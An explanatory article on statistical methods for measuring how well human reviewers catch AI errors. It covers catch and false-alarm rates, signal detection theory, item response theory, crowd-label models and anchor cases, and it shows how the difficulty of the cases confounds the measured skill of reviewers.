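# Separating reviewer skill from case difficulty when measuring human oversight of AI

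## Why a catch rate mixes the reviewer with the cases

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that an AI tool has already marked, or a programmer reviews code that a model wrote. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. That depends largely on whether people notice the system's errors, and the obvious way to measure this is to count how many of the errors they flag.

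A reviewer is a person who checks work, also called an overseer when the work comes from an AI. Each item they judge, such as an AI answer, an X-ray or a set of accounts, is a case. The catch rate is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and psychologists call it the hit rate. It is easy to compute, but it can be high because the reviewer is good or because the errors were easy to see.

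Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each receive 100 faulty cases, some with easy errors and some with hard ones.

| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85 of 100 |
| Reviewer B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 |

B does better than A on both the easy errors and the hard ones, but still ends up 26 points behind. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. It comes entirely from the case mix, the distribution of difficulty and type among the cases a reviewer receives. If they swapped piles, B would catch about 90 errors and A would catch 50. A department that sends its hardest cases to its most experienced people will produce piles much like these, and its best reviewers will then have the worst figures.

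The correction is simple here because the table has separate columns for easy and hard. Real errors don't have such labels, so an evaluator usually has to infer difficulty, which means how hard a case is for a stated group of reviewers to judge correctly under stated conditions. Evaluators often infer it from the same flags they use to score the reviewers.

### Catch rate, false alarms and accuracy

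If 50 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong, the prevalence, or share of faulty cases, is 5%. A reviewer who flags 40 of the 50 has a catch rate of 80%. If the same reviewer also flags 190 of the 950 sound answers, the false-alarm rate is 20%, and most of the flags (190 of 230) are mistaken. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flagged all 1,000 answers without reading them would have a catch rate of 100%.

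Overall accuracy is no substitute, because it depends on what share of the cases should be flagged. The reviewer above gets 80% of the 1,000 verdicts right, while one who never flags anything gets 95%.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They heard the same ten recordings in each of four blocks, while the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The participants' assisted accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them first judged each recording alone, and their unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The fall in assisted accuracy does not by itself show that the participants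 became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, because the AI also made more mistakes for them to catch.

Participants could have behaved the same way throughout and still produced both figures. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so their 58% accuracy there was also the rate at which they overruled wrong advice. If they had overruled wrong advice at that rate from the start, and accepted correct advice 84% of the time, their accuracy in the first block would have been 81%, which matches the observed figure. The drop in accuracy would then be due to the AI being wrong more often. (The last block also paired each sound with the wrong image, as an extra warning sign, which makes it harder to compare with the others.) This does not affect the more worrying finding that assisted doctors fell below their unassisted baseline once the AI became unreliable.

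All of these rates require a reference answer, the verdict that evaluators treat as correct when they score a reviewer. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies it. In a hospital, it may come from a later biopsy or a more senior colleague, but there is no reference answer for errors that nobody ever noticed. Those errors are missing from the denominator, which makes the catch rate too high.

### The spectrum effect

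Medicine encountered the case-mix problem early, when evaluating diagnostic tests. Evaluators tried new tests on patients with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers, and the tests separated the two groups very well. When doctors then used them on people with early or mild disease, the tests missed many cases. The chemistry was the same in both settings, but advanced disease produces more of what a test measures, so more of the advanced cases exceed the cutoff. Researchers call this change in sensitivity with case severity the spectrum effect, and it means that sensitivity is not a fixed property of the test.

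The false-alarm rate also depends on the cases, specifically on which people without the disease are tested. A test will raise more false alarms among patients who come to a clinic with some other complaint than among healthy volunteers, because the patients often look ill and the volunteers rarely do.

A human reviewer is a test in this sense. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 85% with one pile of errors and 50% with the other, without having changed. This is a problem for AI oversight because the pile changes whenever the model does. For example, A might oversee a model that makes 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and catch 81 of the easy errors and 4 of the hard ones. If an updated version makes only 10 of each, A catches 9 of the easy errors and 4 of the hard ones. The catch rate falls from 85% to 65%, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 15 to 7. Someone watching only the catch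 rate would raise an alarm, even though the overseer is as good as before and the system is safer. An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake, by testing overseers on blatant errors and reporting a high catch rate that is little evidence of how well they catch subtle ones.

### Signal detection: taking out the threshold

Reviewers also differ in how readily they raise a flag. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell faulty and sound cases apart.

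The theory supposes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more on average, sound cases less, and the two groups overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. In the simplest version the evidence from each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. At a d′ of zero the reviewer cannot tell the groups apart at all. (This "sensitivity" is a different quantity from the medical one, which is just the catch rate.)

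Two observed rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. If the mean of the sound cases is at 0, the mean of the faulty cases at d′ and the threshold at t, then the share of sound cases above the threshold has a z of −t, and the share of faulty cases above it has a z of d′ − t. Subtracting the first z from the second gives d′, as in the first formula. The second formula gives t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two means. A negative c means that the reviewer flags readily, and a positive c means that they want a lot of evidence first.

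Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors with 20% false alarms, and another catches 93% with 42% false alarms. The first has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. The second has a d′ of 1.48 + 0.20 = 1.68 and a c of −0.64. They are equally good at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but the second flags cases more readily. On the 1,000 answers above, the second reviewer would catch six or seven more errors and wrongly flag about 209 more sound answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does, and has no bearing on skill.

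The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same relationship by plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold the reviewer might adopt. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a better reviewer's curve bows further towards the corner where the catch rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The 80/20 and 93/42 reviewers are at different points on the same curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one, which is about 88% for a d′ of 1.68. Experimenters can trace the curve by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, since each confidence level can serve as a threshold.

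A sensible reviewer will move the threshold when circumstances change. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best threshold from the frequency of faults, the reviewer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold gives a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% if half the cases are faulty. If 5% are faulty, the best threshold gives a catch rate of about 18%, with false alarms on about one sound case in 200. So the catch rate could, in theory, fall from 80% to 18% with no loss of skill. Experiments with rare targets test how far real people behave this way.

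The software's design can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but saw no recommendation. Compared with no help, recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the threshold, and d′ did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold.

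This result is tentative. Each participant judged only 20 cases, ten of them in a training phase, so individual estimates are rough, and failing to find a difference in d′ is weak evidence that there was none. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme rather than catching an error by the AI. Still, accuracy did not differ significantly either, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

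### What d′ leaves in

None of this accounts for difficulty. Suppose that A and B from the opening example both have a false-alarm rate of 20%. Across all cases, d′ is 1.88 for A and 1.07 for B, so A still looks far better. When the errors are split by difficulty, B is ahead again, by 2.49 to 2.12 on the easy ones and 0.84 to 0.59 on the hard ones. This can happen because d′ is the distance between the two bell curves, which increases when the reviewer is sharper and also when the errors are easier.

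Mixing easy and hard errors also creates a smaller problem. The combined group spreads out more than the sound cases do, so the two curves have different widths. The simple formula then gives a somewhat different d′ at different thresholds, and even its separation of skill from threshold is only approximate.

### Signal detection applied to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought this framework to the oversight debate. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and they divide detection into sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is how inclined they are to report one given the evidence they perceive. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. The framework is harder to apply to unfairness, because there is no reference answer to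 score against until someone chooses a standard of fairness. They also list features of the task, the system and the person that may alter sensitivity or response bias, so on their account, too, sensitivity depends partly on the work under review. Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's capability to identify them.

In this setting, the reviewer usually has to detect bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI, using one number for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and another for the general tendency to accept it. A neutral tendency works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but a stronger tendency to accept works better when the AI is more accurate. A low rate of overruling can therefore be sound policy with one AI and deference with another,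 where deference means accepting an answer without an independent reason to think it right.

Separating a reviewer's skill from their threshold for objecting requires sound cases as well as faulty ones, and experiments on oversight do not always include both. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, with each answer already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. They randomly labeled the proposal as coming from a human colleague or an AI. When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' own grades ended up 22% further from the fair grade under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Because the labels were assigned at random and the exercise was the same under both, differences in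 teacher skill or exercise difficulty cannot explain the result for harsh grades. A higher threshold for contradicting a strict AI could explain it, but signal detection cannot confirm this because every proposed grade was wrong, so there is no false-alarm rate.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and that those assigned to do so can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The article does not specify how to measure their skill. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a 2026 amendment postponed the oversight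 obligations but did not change them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

### Skill, threshold and difficulty

Let s be the reviewer's skill, k the difficulty of the faulty cases and t the threshold, all on the same scale of evidence. In the simplest model, the distance between faulty and sound cases is s − k, and the z of the catch rate is s − k − t. From a catch rate of 80%, an evaluator can infer only that s − k − t equals 0.84. An excellent reviewer with hard cases can produce that value, and so can a mediocre reviewer with easy cases, or a mediocre reviewer with hard cases who flags almost everything.

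The evaluator can get t from the false-alarm rate, but only with sound cases among the faulty ones and trustworthy reference answers for both. The sound cases must also be about equally confusing for every reviewer being compared. That leaves s − k, the reviewer's skill minus the difficulty of the cases. More verdicts from one reviewer on the same set of cases can't separate the two, because adding the same amount to both leaves every predicted rate unchanged.

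To isolate reviewer skill, the evaluator has to control case difficulty or measure it separately. Giving every reviewer the same cases makes difficulty identical for all of them, and assigning cases at random makes it equal on average. If several reviewers judge each case and their sets of cases overlap, item response theory can estimate difficulty and skill together. The evaluator can also plant errors of a known kind, but the result then applies to planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors.

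Even then, the model assumes that a case that is hard for one reviewer is hard for the others. If reviewer A is better at spotting faulty arithmetic and reviewer B is better at spotting invented citations, we can't say which is more skilled overall until we specify how often each kind of error will appear in the work.

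## Item response theory: placing reviewers and cases on one scale

Exam boards have a similar problem, since a mark of 70% can come from a strong student or an easy paper. They usually solve it with item response theory, a family of models that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty from one table of right and wrong answers. In oversight, the people are reviewers, the questions are cases, and a right answer is a correct verdict.

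The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the reviewer's ability and b is the difficulty of the case. Only the difference between them matters. A reviewer whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct verdict, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability pulls ahead. Two reviewers and two cases show how this works:

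| | Easy case (b = −1) | Hard case (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reviewer (θ = 1) | 88% | 27% |
| Weaker reviewer (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |

If the weaker reviewer gets only easy cases and the stronger one only hard cases, the weaker one will look far better, by 73% to 27%. The model undoes this by working in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the Rasch model the log-odds are simply θ − b. They are 2 and 1 for the two reviewers on the easy case, and −1 and −2 on the hard one, so the gap is 1 both times. (The gap in percentage points also happens to be the same here, at 15, but on a case of difficulty 5 it would be about one point, while the gap in log-odds would still be 1.)

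The case's difficulty cancels out when two reviewers are compared because it is subtracted from both their abilities. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook that applies exam theory to AI, explain that it allows fair comparisons between people who answered different questions, as long as the questions' difficulties are all on one scale. They also prove that, under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information a person's answers provide about their ability. Reviewers can therefore be ranked by raw score if they all judge the same cases and the model is right.

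### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, every case separates strong reviewers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model instead gives each case its own discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference between the reviewer's skill, θ, and the case's difficulty, b: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). If a is large, reviewers whose skill is just above the case's difficulty nearly always get it right, and those just below nearly always get it wrong. If a is close to zero, the verdict provides almost no information about the reviewer's skill.

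Statisticians disagree about whether to let discrimination vary between cases. Followers of Rasch regard a case with unusual discrimination as a sign that the test is measuring more than one thing, and would remove it. Others prefer to keep the case and model it, because real tests rarely fit the simpler model. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler model where it fits well enough. Removing cases is a practical problem for oversight, because an AI will keep making the errors in those cases whether or not they fit the model.

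A third parameter, c, allows for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

This matters a lot for yes/no verdicts, because in the Rasch model the chance of a correct verdict falls towards zero as cases get harder, but a coin flip is right half the time. With c at 0.5 and a at 1, the weaker reviewer's chance on the hard case rises from 12% to 56%, and the stronger one's from 27% to 63%. The gap between them in log-odds is about 0.9 on the easy case and 0.3 on the hard one. Difficulty no longer cancels out of the comparison, so an evaluator who fitted the Rasch model to these verdicts would find the reviewers closer together on hard cases than on easy ones.

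The guessing parameter should not always be set to 0.5. A reviewer who can't tell faulty cases from sound ones and flags one in five at random will judge about 20% of the faulty cases and 80% of the sound ones correctly, so the guessing parameter partly reflects the reviewer's threshold for flagging. Accuracy can also fall well below chance when an error looks convincing, because reviewers confidently accept it. A model with a floor of 50% can't represent such a case.

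### Estimating ability and difficulty from one table

Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known in advance. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe the usual way round this, which is to estimate them in turn:

1. Give each reviewer a rough starting ability, such as their number of correct verdicts.
2. Treat those abilities as known, and find the case parameters that best explain the table.
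3. Treat the case parameters as known, and re-estimate the abilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Reviewers don't all need to judge the same cases, but the sets of cases they judge must overlap. If reviewer B catches errors that most other reviewers miss, the model assigns those errors high difficulty and B high ability, even if B's raw catch rate is low.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted chances, unchanged. Evaluators therefore choose a zero by convention. *AUDITA* (2026), a test that compares people with AI at answering questions about audio, sets the average ability to zero. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations gives the same predictions. In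 *Item Response Theory for NLP*, Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) simulated ten test-takers with true abilities from −3.5 to 2.5. The fitted abilities ran from −12.1 to 14.2, though they ranked the test-takers in the correct order. To interpret an ability of 2, we therefore need to know who else is on the scale and how the evaluator fixed it.

A more serious problem appears when two groups share neither cases nor reviewers. Suppose radiologists at two hospitals read only their own hospital's scans. We could add 1 to the ability of everyone at the second hospital and 1 to the difficulty of all its scans, and the model would fit the data just as well. We can use the table to rank radiologists within each hospital, but not to tell whether the second hospital has better radiologists or easier scans. Collecting more scans won't help if each hospital's radiologists still read only their own.

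### Anchor cases when reviewers and the AI both change

AI oversight often has this structure over time. In January one team checks one version of a model, and by June both the reviewers and the version have changed. If the catch rate has fallen, the new reviewers may be less skilled or the new version's errors may be subtler.

Anchor cases, which both teams judge, connect the two tables. Suppose the evaluator fits each month separately and sets each team's average ability to zero. The January errors have an average difficulty of 0 on the January scale, and the June errors have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the June scale. Among the cases are 40 old errors that both teams saw. Their average difficulty is 0.5 in January but 0.1 in June. The errors themselves have not changed, so the June team must be better by 0.4. Adding 0.4 to every June number puts both months on the January scale:

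| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability of reviewers | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average difficulty of the AI's new errors | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average difficulty of the anchor cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catch rate, average reviewer on average new error | 50% | 43% |

The team got better at catching errors, but the catch rate fell because the errors' difficulty increased by more than the team's skill. Without anchor cases, the evaluator would see only the catch rate in the last row.

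This method depends on the anchor cases being as difficult in June as in January. They won't be if a reviewer remembers them, if somebody has used them in training, or if the old model's writing style makes them recognizable among newer answers. It is sensible to use a few dozen anchors, mix them in unannounced and keep them secret. Evaluators can also compare the anchors with each other. If 38 of the 40 have become easier by about the same amount and the other two by much more, those two have probably leaked.

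Reviewers who work in both periods could serve as the link instead, but their ability would have to stay constant, and they learn. Anchor cases are usually safer because a stored answer does not change.

### Severity, threshold and skill

Some exam markers are harsher than others, so a many-facet Rasch model adds a term for the marker's severity. The log-odds of a higher grade are then the student's proficiency, minus the difficulty of the task, minus the severity of the marker. If markers overlap on enough essays, the model can estimate all three and correct the grades of students who had a harsh marker.

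A reviewer's severity reflects a low threshold for flagging AI outputs, not skill. To measure skill, the evaluator has to model whether each verdict was right.

Engelhard, Wang and Wind did this for essay markers in *A tale of two models*. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2018) introduces the special issue in which the paper appeared. Twenty trained markers each graded the same 100 school essays in two domains, ideas and organization, and language. A marker's grade counted as correct only if it exactly matched the grade from a panel of three experts. The model then estimated how accurate each marker was, how hard each essay was to grade accurately, and how hard each domain was. Markers matched the experts 54% of the time on ideas and organization and 72% on language. Individual markers' accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, or from 0.25 to 1.02 on the log-odds scale.

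When verdicts are flags, fitting the Rasch model only to faulty cases counts every flag as correct, so the estimated "ability" is skill minus the reviewer's threshold for flagging. The two equally skilled reviewers from the section on signal detection, one with 80% catches and 20% false alarms and the other with 93% and 42%, would get ability estimates 1.2 log-odds apart.

The remedy is to put case difficulty into the signal detection model. With s for skill, t for threshold and k for the difficulty of a faulty case, as before, the model has one equation for each kind of case:

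Faulty case: z(chance of a flag) = s − k − t

Sound case: z(chance of a flag) = m − t

The new parameter, m, measures how suspicious a particular sound case looks. Each reviewer has their own s and t, and each case has its own k or m. Once the evaluator fixes the averages of k and m at zero, the sound cases determine the thresholds, and the faulty cases then determine the skills. This model is the closest of these to what oversight needs, but it requires overlapping reviewers on both sound and faulty cases, with reference answers for all of them.

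### Estimating skill without reference answers

Reference answers are often expensive or missing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual observers' error rates without them, using medical records as an example. Companies that pay large online crowds to label data later adopted the idea.

For flags, the method gives each reviewer a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. It starts with a guess at which cases are faulty, usually the majority verdict. It then estimates every reviewer's two rates as though that guess were true, uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each case is faulty, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Votes from more reliable reviewers count for more. Suppose that 20% of cases are faulty and three reviewers each have an 80% catch rate and a 20%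 false-alarm rate. If two of them flag a case and one doesn't, each flag multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 4, and the missing flag multiplies them by ¼. This gives even odds that the case is faulty, although the majority flagged it.

Two reviewers are not enough to estimate each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate along with the prevalence, which are five unknowns in total. Two reviewers can produce four patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data contain only three free numbers. With a third reviewer, there are seven unknowns and seven free numbers. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers on this basis, with the example of three radiologists who independently assessed the same patients.

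The Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added one in 2009 with a model called GLAD, which estimates the true labels, the labelers' abilities and the difficulty of each image together. In Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, the formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−αβ)

Here α is the labeler's ability and 1/β is the difficulty of the image. This model multiplies α by β, whereas the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability. As an image gets harder, every labeler's chance of being right moves towards 50%. A labeler with an α of zero is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

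In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. The simulation made the errors independent, which favors all such models. In another test, 20 online workers sorted 160 real photographs of smiles into genuine and social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote.

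In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard one-, two- and three-parameter exam models to six crowd-labeled datasets while withholding the known answers. On most datasets, the estimated abilities and difficulties correlated strongly with those they got when they supplied the answers. Recovery seemed to get harder as the models gained parameters. They also point out that the one- and two-parameter models fit equally well if we reverse every true label and the sign of every ability and difficulty, so the verdicts alone can't show whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Starting from the majority verdict resolves this by assuming that the crowd is mostly right.

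### When reviewers share a mistake

All of these methods use agreement as evidence of truth. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model is that one annotator's response carries no information about another's once we know the true answer. This assumption fails if several people are misled by the same error.

Suppose reviewers P, Q and R each check 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones. All three pass every sound answer and catch the same 80 errors, but only R catches the other 20, which are persuasive. R is therefore perfect, and P and Q each have a catch rate of 80%. A Dawid–Skene analysis starts from the majority verdict, which counts the 20 persuasive errors as sound answers. P and Q then appear perfect, while R appears to have wrongly flagged 20 of 120 sound answers, or 17%. Further rounds of estimation don't correct this,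 because the wrong account fits the verdicts better than the true one. The model assumes that reviewers err independently, and if P and Q each missed 20% of errors independently, they would sometimes disagree. They never do.

GLAD's difficulty term can't represent an error that misleads most competent people, because the formula gives anyone with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right. When most of them do make the same error, the model fits best by treating the majority as correct.

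It is not clear how often this happens among people who oversee AI, but the effect is large among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

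Shared difficulty explains little of this. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates on items of each difficulty level, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Dawid–Skene and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct answers. Sorting items into three difficulty levels accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, and ten levels for 14%. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which may not capture what is hard for a model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that dependence is to be expected because AI judges share training data, model families and later stages of training.

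Human annotators were more independent on Kohli's measure. But people who read the same fluent explanation from the same AI share a source of error that ordinary crowd workers lack, and it is strongest for the errors that matter most. An evaluator should have experts check at least a sample of cases, including some that everybody agreed on. Whitehill and colleagues' method can hold the known labels fixed while it estimates the rest. In the example above, a few expert verdicts on the disputed cases would be enough to show that R was right.

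### Observed over expected catches

An evaluator who has a rough measure of difficulty may not need a full model. The simplest adjustment is to divide the number of errors a reviewer caught by the number a reference group would have caught in the same cases.

Suppose the reference group catches 90% of easy errors and 45% of hard ones. Reviewer A from the opening example reviewed 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, so the expected number of catches is 81 + 4.5 = 85.5. A caught 85, a ratio of 0.99. Reviewer B reviewed 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones, so the expected number is 18 + 36 = 54. B caught 59, a ratio of 1.09. B is ahead on this measure, despite a raw catch rate 26 points lower than A's.

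Luck alone would move a reference reviewer's total on B's pile up or down by about 4.6 catches, so five extra catches are weak evidence that B is better than average. The ratio depends slightly on the pile, because there is less room to improve on the reference group's 90% catch rate for easy errors than on its 45% rate for hard ones. A perfect reviewer would score 1.11 on easy errors alone and 2.22 on hard errors alone. With A's cases and the same skill, B would have caught about 90.5 errors and scored 1.06. Each ratio is a fair comparison with the reference group on that reviewer's own cases, but only an approximate comparison between two reviewers with very different piles.

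To compare A and B directly, the evaluator can apply each reviewer's catch rates to the same mix of errors. With equal numbers of easy and hard errors, A would catch 65% and B 72.5%. This comparison is fairer, but it relies heavily on A's catch rate for hard errors, which comes from only ten cases.

Neither calculation adjusts for how readily a reviewer flags cases, so someone who flags everything will have an excellent ratio. The evaluator should compute the same ratio for false alarms and report both. The reference rates should come from people other than the reviewers being scored, or each reviewer partly sets their own standard. If a fitted item response model is available, its predicted chances of a catch can replace the two broad categories, and the sum of those chances over the reviewer's cases is the expected number of catches.

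### Testing the assumptions

A single ability score makes sense only if people who are better at catching one kind of error are generally better at catching the others. Truong and Koyejo describe Andersen's test, a check on the Rasch model. The evaluator splits people into high and low scorers, estimates the case difficulties separately for each group, and checks whether the two sets of estimates agree. If they don't, a model with several abilities per person may fit better, such as one for checking arithmetic and one for checking sources. The evaluator then has to report a separate score for each ability, or decide how much each kind of error counts toward a combined score.

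Individual reviewers can also fail to fit the model. In the essay study, one marker with an accuracy of 57% did worse than expected on easy essays and better than expected on hard ones. A single number describes such a marker poorly, and it would be worth finding out how they were judging the essays.

**The same order of difficulty for everyone**

A case shows differential item functioning when people of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for this in a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and six chatbots. For each question, they predicted whether a test-taker would answer correctly from their score on the other 21, then checked whether knowing if the test-taker was a student or a chatbot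 improved the prediction. It did for ten questions, four of which favored the chatbots and six the students.

The differences were large. On a question about tracking a solution's concentration through several steps, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot attempts were correct. On one that relied on the wording of a statement about gas volumes, the figures were 78% and 37%. The easier question for students was the harder one for chatbots, so no single difficulty scale could serve both. An evaluator who calibrated cases on AI judges and then used those difficulties to score people would make systematic mistakes. To test for false positives, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. Three questions still came up in more than 10% of those runs, and all three were poor measures of ability in the first place. (The chatbot data came from 20 attempts by each of six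 systems, which is much less varied than the same number of students.)

The groups in an oversight study might be programmers and lawyers, or people with and without an AI assistant. Cases that function differently across the groups shouldn't serve as anchors. If most cases function differently, the test for this can't detect it properly, because it matches people by overall score, which is also affected.

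In the essay study, three of the 20 markers were significantly better in one domain than in the other, after adjusting for each domain's overall difficulty. Two were relatively better at judging ideas and one at judging language. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one such result by chance, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

A case's discrimination can help check its reference answer. If strong reviewers get a case wrong more often than weak ones do, its discrimination is negative, and the reference answer may be wrong. Lalor and colleagues found that negative discrimination picked out faulty questions in a well-known reading-comprehension test, while a value near zero can mean that a question is ambiguous. An expert should review these cases before anyone deletes them, because a case with a correct reference answer and a clever trap can also produce this pattern.

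Ranking reviewers reliably takes many verdicts from each one. Each marker in the essay study made 200 judgments, and the standard error of each accuracy score was about 0.16. The scores were precise enough to separate the best marker from the worst, but not to rank the ones in between. The reliability was 0.47, so a little under half of the variation in the scores reflected real differences between markers and the rest was noise. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many judgments.

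Catch rates are even harder to estimate, because only faulty cases count. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, the 95% range for the true rate is about 57% to 92%. When 5% of cases are faulty, a reviewer needs about 400 cases to see 20 errors and 4,000 to see 200. Models that assume reviewers come from a common population can make the estimates more stable by pulling extreme scores towards the average, but they can't replace missing information. When each reviewer has seen few errors, it is often better to report the group's skill than to rank individuals.

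### Measuring difficulty from outside

The method so far estimates case difficulty from the verdicts of the reviewers being scored, so each score depends on who else took part, and a mistake that everyone shares can distort the whole scale. We could instead measure difficulty separately, for instance by the time an expert needs for each case.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this for AI systems at METR, an organization that evaluates them. They paid skilled people to attempt software tasks, and used the logarithm of the average time of those who succeeded as the difficulty of each task. The rest of the model resembles the two-parameter one:

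P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because t is fixed beforehand, one system's score doesn't change when another joins the comparison, and the scale has units people understand. Human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

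But how long a task takes depends on who does it. On a handful of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Counting only successful attempts also makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest often gave up.

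To apply this to oversight, the evaluator should time experts as they look for the error, because the time needed to produce the work can be a poor guide to how hard the error is to find. A report that took a week to write may contain an obvious mistake, and it may take hours to show that a one-line answer is wrong. Even timing the search won't capture some of the difficulty. An expert may approve an answer in two minutes because it looks right, and the evaluator then has no time to record for finding the error.

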